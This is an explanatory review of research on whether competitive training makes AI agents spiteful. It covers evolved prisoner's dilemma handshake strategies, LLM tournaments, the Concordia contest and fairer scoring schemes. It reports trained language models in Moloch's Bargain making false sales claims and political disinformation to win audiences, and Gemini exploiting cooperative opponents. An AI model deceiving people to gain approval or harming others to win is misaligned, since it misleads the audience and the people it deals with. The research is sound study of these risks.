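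The most successful result was a lookup table that chose each move from the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. In a tournament of 176 strategies, it averaged 2.955 points per round and typically won 48 of its 175 matches. Aggravater, a program that opens with three defections, typically won 162. None of the 15 highest scorers was among the 15 programs with the most match wins.

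The three best strategies never defected first, but they quickly learned to retaliate. Harper and colleagues suggest that the training opponents may explain why exploitative strategies did not emerge, since several of these opponents punish defection harshly. Training only against unconditional cooperators would have favored defection, because defecting against them earns 5 points a round.

The training software could also select strategies by their lead over opponents, but the researchers did not use that option. They thought it might produce strategies closer to the zero-determinant kind. Their results show that training for points can produce cooperation, but not what training for a lead would have produced from the same starting point.

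### Strategies trained to take over a population

*Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) provides the closest comparison. It uses the Moran process, a standard model of evolution in a small population. Every player plays a match against every other. One player then reproduces, with a probability proportional to its total points, and its copy replaces a player chosen at random. These steps repeat until everyone uses the same strategy.

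To train a strategy, the researchers filled half of a population with copies of it and the other half with copies of one of 150 opponents. They selected the versions that took over the population most often. Each version competed with its opponent for the same places, so it could gain by lowering the opponent's score.

In a population of twelve with six players of each type, every player has five matches against its own type and six against the other. A candidate's lead over an opponent is therefore

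5 × (candidate's points against its own type − opponent's points against its own type) + 6 × (candidate's points against the opponent − opponent's points against the candidate).

A candidate does well on this measure if it cooperates with its own copies and tries to outscore everyone else, which requires it to tell copies from other opponents.

Two of the three trained strategies evolved a way to recognize copies of themselves. TF1 opens by cooperating twice and then defecting. If the opponent does the same, TF1 cooperates with it. Otherwise, TF1 almost always ends up defecting. TF2 uses a similar sequence. Knight and colleagues call this a handshake. It works like the codes that the Southampton team designed for its programs, except that it evolved during training.

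A simpler strategy called Collective Strategy, whose handshake its designers wrote by hand, shows why this helps. It cooperates in the first round, defects in the second, and then cooperates only with opponents that did the same. In a 200-round match, it earns 598 points against its own copy. It beats tit-for-tat 206 to 201, while two tit-for-tat players earn 600 each. In a population of twelve, the totals are:

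| Handshakers | Tit-for-tat players | Each handshaker's points | Each tit-for-tat player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2,266 | 6,201 |
| 6 | 6 | 4,226 | 4,206 |
| 11 | 1 | 6,186 | 2,211 |

A lone handshaker does very badly. When handshakers and tit-for-tat players are equal in number, the handshakers score slightly higher, although all twelve players would have earned 6,600 points each if they had cooperated throughout. Once handshakers are in the majority, a tit-for-tat player has little chance against them. Learning a handshake therefore helps a strategy trained from an even split, but not one that has to spread from a single copy.

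Knight and colleagues found this difference in simulations with 164 strategies. They tested how often a single newcomer took over a population of 14 and how often the residents resisted. If all players scored equally, a newcomer would take over about 7 percent of the time. Populations of Collective Strategy, TF1 or TF2 resisted more than 99 percent of the time on average. The best invader was a strategy trained for points, which took over 21 percent of the time. TF2 ranked only 30th as an invader and TF1 46th.

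The simulations also show how much a tiny population favours strategies that beat their opponent. With two players, where only the relative score in one match counts, always defect ranked second and an extortion strategy ranked 16th. As invaders in a population of 14, they ranked 101st and 145th.

The researchers conclude that the training objective caused the handshakes, because strategies of the same general design did not develop them when trained for points. The calculation above makes this plausible. But the third strategy trained for takeover, TF3, has no handshake and cooperates with anyone, though it tolerates only a few defections. Its training used a smaller population, fewer internal states and occasional errors, and three training runs are too few to tell which of these mattered.

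In the 2017 tournament, TF1 and TF2 won about 136 and 138 of their 175 matches, while the eleven leading strategies trained to score points each won between 34 and 57. Neither TF1 nor TF2 was among the 15 highest scorers.

The strategies trained for points also did well in the 272-strategy tournament that Knight and colleagues published in October 2025. They took 11 of the top 16 places, including the first two. The same lookup table won again, with 2.802 points per round. It cooperated in 76 percent of rounds, compared with 63 percent for the whole field. The top strategies cooperated with each other but much less with low-ranked opponents, which the researchers think they exploited.

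This tournament was not an entirely independent test, because most of the entrants came from the library that had supplied the training opponents. Some untrained programs also did well. Omega Tit For Tat, a hand-written program designed to cope with errors, finished third with 2.786 points, and Borufsen's program from 1980 finished 16th with 2.735.

### Language models in evolutionary tournaments

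The trained strategies above can only cooperate or defect. A language model can also mislead people outside the contest, or fail to reach an agreement that would benefit everyone. These failures may have nothing to do with trying to outscore a rival, and a developer would need different remedies for them.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments that are the most direct successors to Axelrod's and use the same payoffs. The standard population of 24 players contained two copies each of ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and of two language models. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, set at 10, 25 or 75 percent depending on the tournament. Before each move, a language model received the rules, this probability and the history of the match, with instructions to maximise its total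 score and to explain its reasoning before choosing.

Each tournament had five phases. After each phase, the number of copies of a strategy changed with the square of its average score relative to the mean. A strategy that scored 20 percent above the mean would go from two copies to about three.

Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile populations, and did badly as a result. In one tournament, Gemini eliminated the OpenAI model and all but one of its other rivals. In another, with models from three companies, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving and still did better than OpenAI's model.

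These results show that models from different companies had different habits, and that some of those habits survived selection better than others. Selection changed how many copies of each model there were, but no model learned anything from one phase to the next, so the results don't show what selection does to a model.

Gemini was instructed to collect points, so its exploitation doesn't show that it wanted to beat anyone either. When a match has a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, the weight on the next round is only 0.25. With Axelrod's payoffs, no strategy can sustain steady cooperation at that weight, so a player who cares only about points should defect. Instructing Gemini to finish first instead of to collect points would have helped separate the two motives.

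The researchers ran each combination of model generation and match length only once, so chance may have affected which strategies survived. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which are far weaker than current ones, so the differences between companies may not apply to their later models.

### Language models competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The three tasks were writing sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each task they used 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

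In training, the model wrote two messages from the same source. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who said what they thought of each message and which they preferred. In one version, the model learned to reproduce the message the majority preferred. In another, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the simulated people thought. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then checked the trained model's messages for false claims and other harmful content.

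The table gives some of the results for text feedback. A model that had learned nothing useful would win 50 percent of its comparisons with the untrained version.

| Task and type of harm | Model | Comparisons won after training | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
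| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after either kind of training.

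The increases look larger in relative terms than in absolute ones. With text feedback, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 40 percent, or roughly four more pitches out of 1,024. Qwen's social media disinformation rose much more, by about 32 posts. But the untrained model did not make these false claims, and a company sending millions of messages would produce many of them.

The trade-off between success and honesty is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. With the simpler version, Llama won 56.3 percent of its comparisons, 6.3 points more than half, and misrepresentation rose by 5.7 percent. With text feedback, it won 55.9 percent and misrepresentation rose by 14.0 percent. Qwen's sales pitches became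 less accurate but hardly won more often.

The audience bears the harm in this experiment, not the rival. Neither message could change the other, so the comparison gave the model no reason to sabotage its competitor. It rewarded persuading the audience, and a false claim can be persuasive. A reward without a comparison, such as the number of people who say they would buy the product, might well have had the same effect. El and Zou did not train a model on such a reward, so their results cannot show that competition itself made the messages less honest.

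Some of the persuasion carried over to real people. In a test of Llama's sales pitches, human participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), close to the simulated audience's 55.9 percent. The researchers did not test the other two tasks with human participants.

### Language models that fail to cooperate

An agent can also do badly in a group without harming anyone on purpose. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that tried to measure how well agents cooperate with strangers. The contest used five kinds of simulated situation, including haggling, choosing a pub with friends and organising collective action among workers. A separate program, the game master, described what happened and kept score.

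Contestants wrote code around a language model supplied to them, for example to give it a memory or help it interpret events. They could not use their own model, which kept teams with more money from winning by using a stronger one. Contestants could practise on public scenarios, but the final evaluation used new ones with unfamiliar partners.

In some scenarios most of the group used the contestant's agent, and in others the agent joined a group of players with a different strategy. An agent that cooperates only with its own copies would do well in the first type and could fail in the second. The organisers based an agent's score on the proportion of players who ended up cooperating, and chose scenarios in which an agent could do well only by finding mutual gains.

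The agents had moderate success in negotiation but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Smith and colleagues interpret these failures as a lack of ability. The scoring did not reward agents for making a partner worse off, so the failures are not evidence of spite.

The contest still had to produce a winner, so the organisers ranked the agents by Elo in the new scenarios and then had the top five play each other. There, a finalist could affect its rivals' results. Scoring by cooperation limits the incentive to hurt them, because a finalist that wrecks an agreement is likely to lower its own score too. But hurting one rival helps a finalist more in a field of five than it would in a large one.

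### Could training make an AI spiteful?

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton argued that AI training might produce spiteful agents, which would be worse than the behaviour described so far. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. An agent that gives up points to lower someone else's score isn't necessarily spiteful in this sense, because it might only want to come first.

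An agent that harms rivals in order to win has no reason to continue once the contest is over, but an agent that values the harm itself does. Macé and colleagues worry that two spiteful AI systems in a dispute would be less willing to settle, because each would count the other's losses as a gain and so mind the damage from conflict less.

They describe several ways in which training could favour spite:

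- If a developer keeps the highest-scoring agent in a group, harming the others raises an agent's chance of being kept. A desire to harm them would produce the right behaviour.
- A reputation for spite can make others give way, as in the game of chicken or in the market where an envious firm earned more because its rival cut output.
- An agent that learns by imitating people may copy their taste for revenge.
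- An agent may learn to punish defectors for good reasons and then extend the habit to cases where punishment achieves nothing.

Grim trigger shows how the last of these could go unnoticed. Suppose training ends with two agents that both play grim trigger and make no mistakes. They cooperate in every round, so neither carries out its threat to defect forever, and nothing in training corrects that threat, however excessive it is. After one accidental defection in real use, both agents would lose all the gains from cooperation for the rest of the match.

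The argument holds only if training rewards harm, the agent comes to value harm rather than just use it, and that preference lasts. There is good evidence that selection can reward harm. The handshaking strategies defect against strangers, and in some populations this puts them ahead even though it lowers everyone's score. But the reward for harming a random rival shrinks as the number of competitors grows, and it disappears if the agent cannot affect the scores it has to beat.

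There is much less evidence that such agents want to harm their opponents. TF1 is a machine with 16 internal states, so it makes little sense to ask whether it wants to hurt tit-for-tat or merely defects against it. A more capable agent could learn to behave the same way in training because it wants to win, to collect the reward, or to protect itself from agents it does not recognise. Spite could also explain the behaviour, but the training results alone give no reason to prefer that explanation.

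Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because an agent is likely to preserve what it wants, even if other parts of its behaviour change. But they are mainly concerned with cases where developers have failed to give an AI the goals they intended, and it is hard to see how those developers could still control how spiteful it is. They say they are not confident this can be done, and they list findings that would lead them to drop the idea, such as evidence that the goals an agent picks up early in training have no predictable effect on its final goals.

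Macé and colleagues also consider whether reducing spite could backfire, since others may offer an AI worse terms if they know it is not spiteful. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because other agents will often be unable to tell how an AI's training has changed its preferences.

### Changing how agents are scored

The simplest remedy is to reward an agent for its own points. Macé and colleagues recommend selecting interacting models by absolute instead of relative performance. Organisers of human contests find this hard. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that paying entrants in proportion to their points would reward people just for entering, and that an organiser cannot control how much prestige the winner gets. A developer training an agent has neither problem,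 because the agent's reward is only a number.

Some tasks, however, such as writing a poem or giving advice, have no natural score, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score each one. A developer can still have the agents work separately on these tasks, so that they cannot lower each other's scores.

Rewarding an agent for its own points also doesn't protect people outside the game. If false claims sell more products, an agent trained to sell will learn to make them whether or not it has a competitor. To prevent this, the developer must penalize the harm in the reward or rule it out another way.

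Macé and colleagues also mention the option of giving an agent some reward for benefiting others, the opposite of an envy weight. Too much of this reward makes the agent easy to exploit. With Axelrod's payoffs, suppose that each of the opponent's points is worth β to the agent. Against an opponent who always defects, cooperating is worth 5β per round and defecting is worth 1 + β, so the agent will cooperate if β is above one quarter.

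Oesterheld proposes a way to rank entrants so that harming an opponent doesn't improve an entrant's rank. The organiser divides the entrants at random into two groups. Each entrant plays only against members of the other group but is ranked only against members of its own.

The small population from the discussion of selection shows how this works. One player always defects, three play tit-for-tat, and matches last three rounds. The defector is in group A with one of the tit-for-tat players:

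| Player | Points if everyone plays everyone | Points if the groups play each other |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect (group A) | 21 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat (group A) | 20 | 18 |
| Tit-for-tat (group B) | 20 | 11 |
| Tit-for-tat (group B) | 20 | 11 |

In the divided tournament, the defector harms only the players in group B, and it loses to the other member of group A.

Oesterheld acknowledges that the results are less reliable because each entrant meets only about half as many opponents (20 instead of 39 in a tournament with 40 entrants). Observers might also combine the two rankings and declare an overall winner, which would bring back some of the incentive to harm opponents. He suggests publishing less detailed scores to make this harder, but this would also hide how close the top entrants were.

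The division would not stop a team like Southampton's. Team members in group B could give points to a leader in group A and defect against the leader's rivals. An organiser would still have to limit the number of entries from each team.

Oesterheld guesses that the incentive for spite is fairly small in ordinary prisoner's dilemma tournaments, because players have no way to hurt each other without losing much themselves. He expects it to matter more in complex games. If a player could secretly take 100 points from an opponent without losing any of its own, an entrant who cared about rank would always do so, while one who cared only about its own points would have no reason to. Many tasks for AI agents are closer to this case than the prisoner's dilemma is, since an agent that can run code or send messages has many more ways to interfere with others.

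### Choosing partners and reporting results

Training with many partners can weaken the incentive for spite, just as having many entrants does in a round robin, but only if they all compete for the same places. Oesterheld notes that even then, two leading contenders who can recognise each other are effectively playing a zero-sum game, no matter how many others have entered.

Cooperation can survive selection in a large population even when agents make mistakes. Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin (2026), in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, simulated 100 players with Axelrod's payoffs and a 2 percent chance that a move went wrong. In the long run, players cooperated about 81 percent of the time, and reciprocal strategies that remembered two rounds made up 61 percent of the population. Cooperation broke down when the error rate exceeded about 15 percent.

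Training partners should also differ from each other. An agent that trains only with copies of itself may learn a private signal for recognizing them and defect against anyone else. An agent that trains only with very forgiving partners may learn to exploit them. Testing with unfamiliar partners, as the Concordia contest did, can reveal both problems, provided some of those partners retaliate and others don't.

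A developer can also report both how many points an agent earned and how far it finished ahead of its partners. Either number can mislead without the other. Harper and colleagues ran their tournament both without errors and with a 5 percent chance that a move was reversed, and some of the same strategies had very different records:

| Strategy | Points per round, no errors | Matches won out of 175 | Points per round, 5% errors | Matches won out of 175 |
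|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 2.912 | 43 | 2.410 | 138 |
| 16-state machine | 2.952 | 57 | 2.375 | 103 |
| DBS, written to handle errors | 2.857 | 32 | 2.573 | 103 |

The same neural network, rewarded in training only for points, won three times as many matches once moves could go wrong. So a rise in match wins is not evidence that an agent has become more competitive. There is more reason to suspect that an agent is giving up points to beat its opponents if a new version wins more matches but scores fewer points under the same conditions.

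To find out whether an agent values harm for its own sake, a developer would have to remove its other reasons for causing harm. The Sharing Game described earlier could serve as a model, because the other player cannot respond. If the players are not ranked afterwards and never meet again, an agent that cares about points or about winning contests should take the option that gives it more points. But if the points were worth nothing to the agent, its choice would reveal little, as with the unpaid participants. The test would therefore be more informative with a reward that the agent had learned to pursue in training.
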